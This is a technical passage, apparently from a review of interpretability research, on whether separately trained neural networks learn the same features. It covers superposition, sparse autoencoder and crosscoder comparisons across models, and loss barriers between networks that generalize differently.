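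An earlier proof showed that, apart from exceptional weights, these changes and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries of an ordinary attention layer. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) built on this to prove the corresponding result for attention with rotary position encoding, which is now common in language models. This encoding rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the distance between two words, so only matrices that rotate and rescale each of those pairs are compatible with it. For the attention scores of a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of adjustable values from 4,096 to 64.

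They then replaced the first attention layer of a trained transformer, retrained only that layer from different seeds, and averaged the retrained layers. Reordering the heads alone left 62–91% of the unaligned loss barrier, depending on the dataset and position encoding. Aligning the matrices inside each head as well reduced this to 7–12%. Since both copies of the new layer connect to the same frozen layers, the residual stream has the same axes in both, which makes alignment much easier than for two independent transformers.

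When the researchers retrained the whole transformer, they found connectivity on small datasets but not on ImageNet or three larger text collections. They caution that a failed search does not rule out connectivity, because nobody has a complete list of a deep transformer's symmetries or a way to prove that an alignment is the best one.

Reordering can be enough when only the order of components is free to vary. A mixture-of-experts layer has several small feed-forward networks (experts) and a gate that decides how much weight each one gets. Reordering the experts doesn't change the layer's output if the gate's scores are reordered to match. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) put such a layer into trained transformers and retrained only that layer. In vision transformers with two to six layers trained on CIFAR-10, reordering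 the experts and their units reduced the barrier to about 4–11% of its original size. No rotation was needed, but the surrounding layers were kept fixed.

### Features that share units

Aligning two layers by rotation assumes that both contain the same directions. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, breaks this assumption. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks and showed that a network can also compute with features stored this way. Superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning each is usually absent, because two features that rarely occur together can share a unit with little interference.

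Suppose two networks each store four independent features of equal variance, c₁ to c₄, in a linear layer with two units.

- Network A stores c₁ − c₂ and c₃ − c₄.
- Network B stores c₁ − c₃ and c₂ − c₄.

If the features are never negative and only one is nonzero at a time, the next layer can recover all four with relus. In A, for example, the relu of the first unit gives c₁ and the relu of its negative gives c₂. Both networks contain the same four features, as the table shows for inputs where one feature equals 1 and the others equal 0.

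| Feature present | Units of A | Units of B |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| c₂ | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| c₃ | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| c₄ | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Yet the two layers match only partially on every comparison. If each feature has variance 1, each unit has variance 2. Each unit of A shares exactly one feature with each unit of B, so all four correlations are 1/2 or −1/2, and no ordering of the units gives an average correlation above 0.5. The CKA score is also 0.5, because the four squared covariances sum to 4 and the denominator is √8 · √8 = 8.

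A linear map can't turn A's activations into B's either. It would have to send (1, 0) to (1, 0), and therefore (−1, 0) to (−1, 0), but feature c₂ is (−1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. Adding a constant, as a stitching connector does, doesn't help. A's activations for c₁ and c₂ average to (0, 0), as do those for c₃ and c₄, so any such connector would give the two pairs the same average, but in B their averages are (½, ½) and (−½, −½).

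The best linear prediction of B's units from A's accounts for half of the variance in B's units. The two layers share one direction exactly, since subtracting the second unit from the first gives c₁ − c₂ − c₃ + c₄ in both. The sum of A's two units is uncorrelated with the sum of B's.

Two networks with the same features can also make different mistakes because they pack those features differently. If c₁ and c₂ both equal 1, A's first unit is 0 and the network loses both features, while B stores them separately. B has the same problem with c₁ and c₃. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, these collisions occur on about 2% of inputs in each network, but mostly on different inputs.

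### Separating the features before comparing networks

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, generalised this kind of example. They wrote the activations of two networks as Y_a = ZA_a and Y_b = ZA_b, where Z contains the values of the shared features on each input, and the matrices A_a and A_b give the weights with which each unit mixes them. If the features are uncorrelated and the units have equal variance, the correlations between units are the entries of A_aᵀA_b. The best one-to-one pairing then scores 1 only if both networks mix the features in the same way, up to the order and signs of the units.

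Their theory separates two causes of a low score. In the first, one network gives every feature its own unit while the other mixes several features in each unit, and correlations fall just as they do for mixtures of units. In the second, both networks mix two features per unit but group them differently, for example (1, 2), (3, 4) in one and (2, 3), (4, 5) in the other. Matched units then share only one feature, which gives a correlation of 0.5 when the weights are equal.

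They also proved that recovering the features exactly would restore a perfect score. This requires each input to contain only a few features, and any small group of features to have nearly perpendicular directions. The four-feature example does not meet the second condition, because c₁ and c₂ point in opposite directions. The activation (−1, 0) could mean c₂ = 1 or c₁ = −1, and we can rule out c₁ = −1 only because we know that features are never negative.

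To test the theory, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their seed to reproduce 64 features, each present 10% of the time, through 8, 16 or 32 ReLU units. Each unit's weights show which features it stores. For the features that both networks represented well, almost no unit had a counterpart in the other network whose weights correlated with its own above 0.5, so the two networks had distributed the same features differently across their units.

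The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's activations and matched the features it found instead of the units. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a larger dictionary. The soft matching score rose sharply for networks with 16 and 32 units, and came close to 1 with 32, where both networks represented nearly all the features. With 8 units the score fell, probably because the two networks had few features in common. If so, the fall suggests that the method doesn't create agreement where there is little.

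The results were less consistent in real image classifiers. For two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds, separating the features raised the score in a deep layer but lowered it in an intermediate one. For two vision transformers, it raised the score in both layers tested, and by more in the deeper one. Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper layers represent rarer, more complex features, which are more likely to share units. They suggest that in intermediate layers, the autoencoder's errors may outweigh the benefit of separating the features.

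They also predicted one network's units from a weighted sum of the other's dictionary features. This generally worked better than using the other network's units, as expected under superposition. In the four-feature example, once A's features are separate, c₁ − c₃ and c₂ − c₄ give B's units exactly. But predicting one network's dictionary features from the other's worked worse than predicting units from units, except in the toy networks with 32 units. Longon and colleagues attribute the worse predictions to errors from two imperfect autoencoders. They also acknowledge that nobody can check how features are packed in the real networks, so the autoencoder might create new representations instead of separating existing ones.

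### Different features or different packing

A failed match is the strongest evidence of different features in a layer just after a ReLU or a similar function. The architecture fixes the axes there, so a network that gave each feature its own unit couldn't rotate the features. A failed match is much weaker evidence in the residual stream, where even two copies of the same network could fail to match if one were rotated. A linear map that accurately predicts each layer from the other on held-out inputs shows that the features are in the same subspace and only the axes differ.

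If the linear map works only partly, the result doesn't show whether the networks share all of their features or only some. Take a third network that stores c₁ − c₂ in one unit and c₅ − c₆ in the other, where c₅ and c₆ are two new features of the same kind. It shares two of A's four features, while B shares all four. Yet both networks have a CKA of 0.5 with A and an average correlation of 0.5 under the best pairing, and in both cases the best linear map explains half of the variance. Any score that depends only on correlations and ignores rotations must be the same for both comparisons.

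| Compared with A | B | Third network |
|---|---|---|
| Features in common | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Linear CKA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average correlation, best pairing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlations of the two pairs | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

The individual correlations differ, but many moderate matches are only weak evidence that the networks distribute the same features differently among their units. Networks whose matched units have half their features in common would also produce moderate matches.

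Looking for particular features gives stronger evidence. If researchers have a candidate feature, such as one of the c's, they can test whether a simple readout with a relu recovers it from each layer. This would work for all four features in A and B, but would fail for c₃ and c₄ in the third network. The readout has to be simple because a flexible one could itself compute the feature from other information in the layer.

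When the features are unknown, a sparse autoencoder can provide candidates. If these dictionary features match across networks much better than units do, and also better than features from an autoencoder with random weights, the networks probably share features but pack them into units differently. Poor matches are harder to interpret, because the networks may have different features or the autoencoder may have missed the shared ones. The networks can also be tested on inputs that combine features that rarely occur together. If they pack the same features differently, they should fail on different combinations.

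## Comparing features extracted by sparse autoencoders

Networks can distribute the same features across their units differently, so researchers often compare the dictionary features of sparse autoencoders instead of units. The main difficulty is that these features also differ between two autoencoders trained on the same network, so a mismatch between networks may come from the autoencoders.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

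A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer that trains on another network's recorded activations. For an activation vector h, it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder turns h into z, a list with one non-negative number per dictionary feature. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in the layer's activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises

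‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activations, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each input.

In the earlier four-feature example, network A stores c₁ − c₂ and c₃ − c₄, and network B stores c₁ − c₃ and c₂ − c₄. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reconstructs either layer exactly when one feature is present. In that order, the directions represent c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄ in A, and c₁, c₃, c₂ and c₄ in B. Swapping the middle two entries of B's dictionary pairs each feature in A with the same feature in B, with a correlation of 1, while no unit in A has a correlation above 0.5 with any unit in B.

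Matching the features of two sparse autoencoders is another permutation problem, because the order of an autoencoder's features is as arbitrary as the order of units in a hidden layer. If both autoencoders were trained on activations from the same network, researchers can pair features by the cosine similarity of their directions. Separately trained networks have unrelated axes, so researchers instead run both networks on the same text and pair the features whose activations correlate most.

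### Dictionaries from different language models

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention layers and carries information forward in a running state. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the 768-dimensional residual stream after each layer of both models. They then used semi-matching to find each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any feature in any Mamba layer, measured on a million tokens of text.

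| Comparison with Pythia's dictionary features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba's dictionary features | 0.74 |
| Dictionary features of a Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| A second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

A direct comparison of units in Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity, but more than 30% of Pythia's sparse autoencoder features had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature in Pythia's layer l most often had its counterpart around layer 2l of Mamba, which has twice as many layers.

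The best matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word or punctuation mark. Features for more complex themes typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and features with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. The simple matches are the weakest evidence of shared learning, because the text determines where a word occurs. Autoencoders find single-word features even in transformers with random weights.

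Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a weaker hypothesis, which is that the dictionaries of different models span similar spaces even if their individual features differ. Their procedure was:

1. Pair each feature in one dictionary with its most correlated feature in the other.
2. Remove pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and features that share a partner.
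3. Put the decoder directions of the remaining pairs in matching order and compare the two tables with similarity scores for whole layers.
4. Repeat the comparison with random pairings.

One score, SVCCA, removes the directions with the least variance from each model's feature table and then applies canonical correlation analysis. The other, representational similarity analysis (RSA), computes the distances between features within each model and measures how closely the two models' distances agree in rank order.

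Features from layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Their RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairings scored close to zero. Middle layers generally matched best. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B had an SVCCA score of 0.3 at layer 25.

These scores cover only the feature pairs that passed the second step, typically about 20% of all pairs and only 7% for the Llama models. Random pairing is also an easy baseline to beat once the researchers have selected pairs that respond to the same words. A harder control compared a trained Pythia-70M with a copy whose weights were random. About 1% of those pairs passed, and their scores were very low, so the text alone doesn't explain the agreement between trained models.

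### Two dictionaries from the same activations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model, the data and the order of the data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's starting weights. They used the Hungarian method to find the best one-to-one pairing of features, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

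TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained from different seeds on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

The overlap fell as the researchers enlarged the dictionary or let more features be active at once, and rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones. This helps reconcile the result with the earlier *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier overlaps above 90% in GPT-2 came from smaller ReLU dictionaries.

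Some of the features without a counterpart were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated test scored that description 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to short fragments inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features that a model uses.

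### A ceiling on comparisons between models

Because of this instability, even two identical networks would not match perfectly. Suppose each autoencoder finds a random 60% of a network's features. Two autoencoders trained on the same network would match on only 60% of their features. If two different networks shared half their features, the match would be about 30%. A researcher who did not correct for the 60% ceiling would underestimate the true overlap by 20 percentage points.

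Dividing 30% by 60% gives the right answer here only because the autoencoders are equally likely to find shared and unshared features. If they find shared features more reliably, the corrected figure is too high.

Wang, Ge and colleagues measured their ceiling directly, by comparing two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model, which makes their result easier to interpret. The average correlation was 0.81 in that comparison and 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba. Most of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect match is therefore present even within one model. Changing the model's seed lowers the correlation by 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only another 0.02. The ceiling of 0.81 looks higher than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, but Wang, Ge and colleagues used the more stable ReLU autoencoders, let features share partners and counted partial matches.

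Lan and colleagues also compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. On Pythia-70M, the average SVCCA score for the same layer was 0.376, where identical autoencoders would score 1. They had trained these autoencoders on far less text than the public ones in their main comparisons, so 0.376 isn't the upper limit for those comparisons. On a one-layer model trained on children's stories, the score across seeds was 0.94. The upper limit should therefore be measured separately for each study, with the same kind of autoencoder and the same amount of training.

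### Stable features, unstable features and their subspaces

Two autoencoders may learn different features because each learns only some of a larger set, or because they divide the same region of activation space differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the second explanation accounts for much of the disagreement. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

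| Autoencoder | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

On average, a feature of the TopK autoencoder with 64 active features reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than the 42% from Pythia, partly because the matching rule is looser. It compares only decoder directions and lets several features match the same one. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable.

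The unstable features mattered less to the model. Because they are rarely active, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them from the reconstruction as stable features, in separate tests. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, while stable ones tended to respond to phrases and grammatical roles. In a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automated tests still rated many features as interpretable, so interpretability scores can't replace the useful check of whether features are stable across seeds.

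To test whether unstable features from different runs occupy a common region, the researchers compared the subspaces those features span. The unstable features were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main dimensions from one run accounted well for the unstable features of another. A classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable features from their directions worked about as well on other runs.

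Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show how this could happen. They built activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Because so many directions share one plane, several different sets of axes can reconstruct the data about equally well. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

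Their result also concerns a single network. Two autoencoders that reconstruct the same activations must cover much of the same space, so finding the same subspaces in both does not show that separately trained networks share those subspaces.

To make dictionaries more stable, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. They also list other methods, such as tying each direction to examples in the data, or ordering the features so that the first few must already give a rough reconstruction. Greater stability doesn't prove that the features belong to the network, because starting every autoencoder from the same weights would also make them agree. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared starting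 seed explains some earlier matches between autoencoders for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

### Dictionaries trained on several models at once

Researchers can avoid matching altogether by training one dictionary on several models. A crosscoder, in the form that *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes, combines two models' activations into one list of feature activations and then reconstructs each model with its own decoder:

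z = σ(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b),  ĥ_A = D_A z + b_A,  ĥ_B = D_B z + b_B.

Feature i has a direction dᵢᴬ in one model and dᵢᴮ in the other. Researchers classify it by its relative decoder norm,

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 0 or 1 means that only one does. But a crosscoder tends to find shared features partly because training it for sparsity favors one feature for both models over two separate ones, even if the shared feature responds to somewhat different things in each. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tests a variant that counters this bias by reserving 10% of the dictionary for shared features, each with the same direction in both models.

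*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that an ordinary crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The paper takes this as a sign that crosscoders overestimate shared structure. A low cosine similarity alone is weak evidence of this, because separately trained models can represent the same feature in unrelated directions. Cosine similarity is more informative when comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy, because the two start with the same axes.

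In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on the final layers of three image models, DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT. At each training step, the encoder for one randomly chosen model produced the feature activations, and the decoders reconstructed all three models' activations from them. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in every model, and the most important ones were often active on the same image patches. Some features for perspective and depth were active only in DinoV2.

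The researchers then compared the joint dictionary with ordinary autoencoders trained on each model alone. Only 23% of the joint dictionary's features for SigLIP, 26% for DinoV2 and 38% for ViT had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, while random directions had none. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training finds shared features that separate training misses. Because autoencoders trained with different seeds learn partly different features, two ordinary autoencoders trained on the same model could show part of this gap.

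*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a joint dictionary on four language models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. The dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in their activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders. Half of the training used all four models to select the active features, and the other half used one randomly chosen model so that each encoder learned to work without the others.

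Correlations between models' features are better evidence of universality when each model's active features are selected separately. Joint selection makes the same features active in every model by design, which raises the correlations. SPARC, an earlier joint method, had higher correlations than SharedSAE under joint selection but lower ones under separate selection. With separate selection, SharedSAE's correlations were 1.8 times those of separately trained autoencoders whose features were matched after training.

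Ognev and colleagues also reconstructed each model's activations from another model's feature activations. For all twelve ordered pairs of models, this worked better than the best linear map with a constant term between the original activations. Networks that pack the same features differently should show this pattern, as A and B do in the four-feature example. But the published scores come from joint voting, in which the target model's activations helped determine which features were active. The linear map didn't have this advantage.

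*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) criticizes earlier joint methods for aligning features only by their position in the dictionary, while each model keeps its own directions. This is a minor problem when asking whether networks learn the same features, since the same feature may point in different directions in different networks. A more serious problem is that the loss rewards the encoders for agreeing. Training a joint dictionary on one trained and one untrained model would show how much agreement the method can produce by itself.

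### Individual features or only subspaces

The evidence for universal features is strongest for simple features. Many of these have nearly identical counterparts in a different architecture, and the average correlation is only slightly lower across architectures than across seeds. For more complex features, moderate correlations are hard to interpret because they could arise from differences in either the networks' features or the autoencoders' dictionaries.

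The evidence for shared subspaces is no stronger, although the claim is often presented as safer. If two models' feature directions differed only by a rotation, RSA would be close to 1. Lan and colleagues found an RSA of 0.195 and an SVCCA of 0.70 for the Gemma pair. SVCCA, like CCA, allows much looser matches than a rotation. Their results therefore support a rough linear correspondence among the selected features, which is weaker than a match up to rotation, and provide little evidence about the features they filtered out.

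A more convincing test would first identify the features that reappear across many autoencoder runs on each model, and then match only those between models. Researchers could estimate the highest match rate to expect by applying the same procedure to two sets of autoencoders for one model, and the lowest by using an untrained model. If nearly all the stable features had one-to-one partners, the networks would share individual features. If few had partners but a linear map connected the spaces they span, the networks would share only the subspaces.

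## Linear connectivity between networks that generalize differently

Two networks can represent the same features and still rely on different ones. An image classifier may represent both an object's shape and the background behind it, yet decide by the background alone. On ordinary photographs, where boats are usually on water, it may do as well as a classifier that decides by shape. The difference appears only on unusual inputs, such as a boat on grass. In 2022, two groups of researchers proposed that loss barriers could reveal such differences. Their results bear on two separate claims:

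- A barrier between two networks means that they solve the task in different ways. Equivalently, networks that solve it in the same way never have a barrier between them.
- The absence of a barrier means that two networks solve the task in the same way. Equivalently, networks that solve it in different ways always have a barrier.

Either claim could be true without the other.

### Language models with nearly equal test scores

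*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared copies of BERT, a transformer language model, fine-tuned on the same task. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained network on a new task. All the copies started from one pretrained checkpoint and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training examples and, in two of the three tasks, the starting weights of a small added output layer.

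| Task | Question | Diagnostic test set | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first? | HANS: pairs where a shortcut gives the wrong answer | 100 |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same thing? | PAWS-QQP: pairs with rearranged words | 100 |
| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | Sentences from linguistics papers not used in training | 48 |

HANS targets several shortcuts. One, lexical overlap, is to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. This fails for the pair "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". Another, constituent overlap, is to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence is a grammatical part of the first. This fails for the pair "If the train stopped, the passengers left" and "The train stopped".

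To measure how well two copies were connected, Juneja and colleagues defined the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between them. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6. The ordinary loss barrier is zero, because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends. The convexity gap is 0.2, because the loss at the third point is 0.2 higher than at the second and fourth. The researchers calculated the gap on 512 ordinary test examples, without using the diagnostic sets, and sorted the copies into two groups so that the gaps between copies in the same group were small.

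| Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS lexical overlap, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 score (1 is perfect) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 score | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, correlation with correct answers | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, unfamiliar papers | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The MNLI groups differed by half a percentage point on ordinary examples and by about 20 points on HANS. The smaller group, with 12 copies, behaved as if sentences were unordered collections of words. The larger group was more sensitive to grammar but relied on a shortcut of its own, since its members tended to do worse on the constituent examples. Neither group had learned to reason reliably about sentences. The correct answer to every HANS example in this test was "no", so random guessing would have scored 50%.

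The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. The PAWS-QQP scores differed by only 0.012, and the smaller CoLA group contained a single network.

### How well the groups predict behaviour

On MNLI, a copy's position relative to the two groups predicted its HANS accuracy much better than the sharpness of its minimum (how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly). When Juneja and colleagues repeated the analysis with 256 examples instead of 512, the correlation weakened to 0.65 in absolute value (about 42% of the variance in HANS accuracy). Replacing the convexity gap with the ordinary barrier gave a correlation of 0.49 (about 24% of the variance).

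The plain distance between two copies' weights also separated the groups clearly and predicted their behaviour, so the barrier may be one of several signs that two training runs diverged. General quality could also explain the difference between groups, because the larger groups did better on ordinary MNLI and QQP examples. Among the MNLI copies, the generally better ones did worse on the constituent examples, which counts against this explanation. The QQP groups differed by seven standard deviations on ordinary examples but by only 2.4 on PAWS-QQP. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that word order may not be what separates the QQP groups.

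Group membership also became more fixed during training. Copies near the boundary between the QQP groups sometimes drifted to the larger group, while those near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre. If this holds more widely, researchers could predict a network's shortcuts before training ends. The gap on MNLI training data was also strongly related to HANS accuracy, so they might be able to make the prediction without a separate test set.

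### Why a shared starting point matters

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that linear connectivity commonly appears when networks share an early part of training or are aligned afterwards. The BERT copies share their early training, so each unit has the same function in every copy when fine-tuning begins. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, unit 7 of one copy still corresponds to unit 7 of another.

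To test whether different numbering explains the barriers, Juneja and colleagues applied the matching methods from Git Re-Basin within each attention head. The methods found no order better than the original, so different numbering probably isn't the explanation, although a better order might exist.

This makes the experiment easier to interpret but limits what it implies about networks trained from different random weights. Those networks usually have barriers before alignment even if they learned the same strategy. Any barrier that remains after alignment could reflect different strategies, a poor search, or a symmetry the search left out. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of small disturbances during training, uses a design that could help distinguish these causes. It compares disturbed and undisturbed copies of a network by the distance between their weights, the barrier between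 them before and after weight matching, and the similarity of their activations.

### Defining a mechanism by what a network ignores

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, gave "solving a task in the same way" a formal definition. They assume that independent attributes, such as shape and background, generate each input. An intervention changes one attribute and leaves the others alone. A network with weights θ is invariant to interventions on attribute i if

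L(original data) = average over values a of L(data with attribute i set to a),

so that changing the attribute does not raise the loss. Let I(θ) be the set of interventions to which the network is invariant. Two networks are mechanistically similar if I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

For example, a network that classifies by background is invariant to changes in shape, and one that classifies by shape is invariant to changes in background, so the two are dissimilar. The definition does not require matching units or steps, so two networks that ignore the same attributes count as similar even if they process the other attributes differently. Of the five meanings of "the same features", this one is closest to "same outputs", but it extends the comparison to deliberately altered inputs. Whether two networks count as similar therefore also depends on which attributes the researchers think to change.

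To know the attributes in advance, Lubana and colleagues planted artificial cues in three image datasets:

- In CIFAR-10, a small box appears at a position that depends on the class.
- In CIFAR-100, the box's colour gives the first digit of the class number and its position gives the second.
- In Dominoes, each CIFAR-10 image is joined to a Fashion-MNIST image of the matching class.

Networks tend to rely on such cues because the cues are easier to learn than the objects. The researchers then tested each network on images with the cue, without it, with a randomized cue, and with the correct cue on a randomly chosen image.

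### Barriers between cue users and cue ignorers

Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 classifiers with and without cues. A barrier separated the two kinds of network on the straight line between them, and it remained after activation matching. Curved paths of low loss did exist. These had the form

(1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂,

where training chose the intermediate weights θ₁₂ to keep the loss low. Networks on the same curve still responded differently to altered images. A curved connection is therefore no evidence of a shared mechanism.

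The barrier after activation matching is also hard to attribute to the cue, because Jordan and colleagues found that even ordinary ResNet-18 networks average poorly after reordering unless their activations are also rescaled. A convincing comparison would include two networks trained from different seeds that rely on the same cue, aligned in the same way. If their barrier were equally large, the cue would not explain it.

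The fine-tuning experiment avoids much of this problem because it compares a network before and after further training. Lubana and colleagues started from networks that relied on the cue and trained them for another 100 epochs on images without it. With a small or medium learning rate, the network usually stayed connected to its starting point and still relied on the cue when it was present. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two and the network ignored the cue.

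If the cue had perfectly predicted the class in the original training data, however, even a small learning rate produced a barrier and a change of mechanism. Such a network had learned nothing about the objects themselves, so it had no other mechanism to use when the cue disappeared. In all these cases, connectivity and mechanism changed together, which fits both claims.

### Using a barrier to remove a shortcut

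If a barrier accompanies a change of mechanism, one could try to force the change by training a network to have a barrier with its former self. Lubana and colleagues called this connectivity-based fine-tuning. It uses 2,500 images without the cue and minimises the sum of three terms:

1. The classification loss on the images without the cue.
2. A barrier term, |1 − loss on images with the cue|, measured at a random point on the line between the current and the original network. It pushes the loss in the middle of the line up to 1.
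3. An invariance term, which brings the average activations for each class closer together for images with and without the cue.

The table gives accuracy for networks whose original training data had the cue in 70% of images. A network that ignores the cue should score about the same in the first three columns. In the last column, it should score at chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100.

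| Dataset and method | No cue | Cue present | Cue randomized | Image randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8% | 98.6% | 27.7% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, full method | 73.2% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-10, no barrier term | 75.9% | 90.0% | 72.1% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary fine-tuning | 40.3% | 99.6% | 12.3% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100, full method | 38.5% | 66.7% | 34.7% | 21.2% |
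| CIFAR-100, no barrier term | 40.2% | 99.9% | 13.7% | 88.9% |

The full method nearly removed the reliance on the cue in CIFAR-10 and reduced it considerably in CIFAR-100. The barrier term was essential for CIFAR-100. In CIFAR-10, the invariance term alone accounted for much of the reduction, so that result is weaker evidence for the link between barriers and mechanisms.

Without the invariance term, some Dominoes networks began to use the cue in reverse, and their accuracy fell when the correct cue was present. Requiring a barrier can therefore move a network to a different mechanism, but it doesn't determine which one. A network could in principle also satisfy the barrier term by swapping some of its own units, which creates a barrier without changing its function. This is unlikely when fine-tuning is short and starts from the original weights.

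### The conjecture and the theorem

Lubana and colleagues conjectured the first claim, that if no reordering linearly connects two networks, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also presents it as a conjecture. In their appendix, Lubana and colleagues prove a restricted version of the second claim, which runs in the opposite direction, for a simple network. They show that no reordering can linearly connect two networks whose mechanisms differ in complexity.

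The network in the theorem has one hidden layer of N relu units and returns their average activation,

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ relu(wᵢ · x).

Only the weights wᵢ are trainable. The argument has two main steps:

1. Let a and b be the weighted sums of two paired units on the same input. The relu of their average is never larger than the average of their relus, and it is smaller if a and b have opposite signs. All the output weights are positive, so no other unit can make up the shortfall. If both networks fit the data perfectly, the blended network can fit it only if paired units are active on the same inputs.
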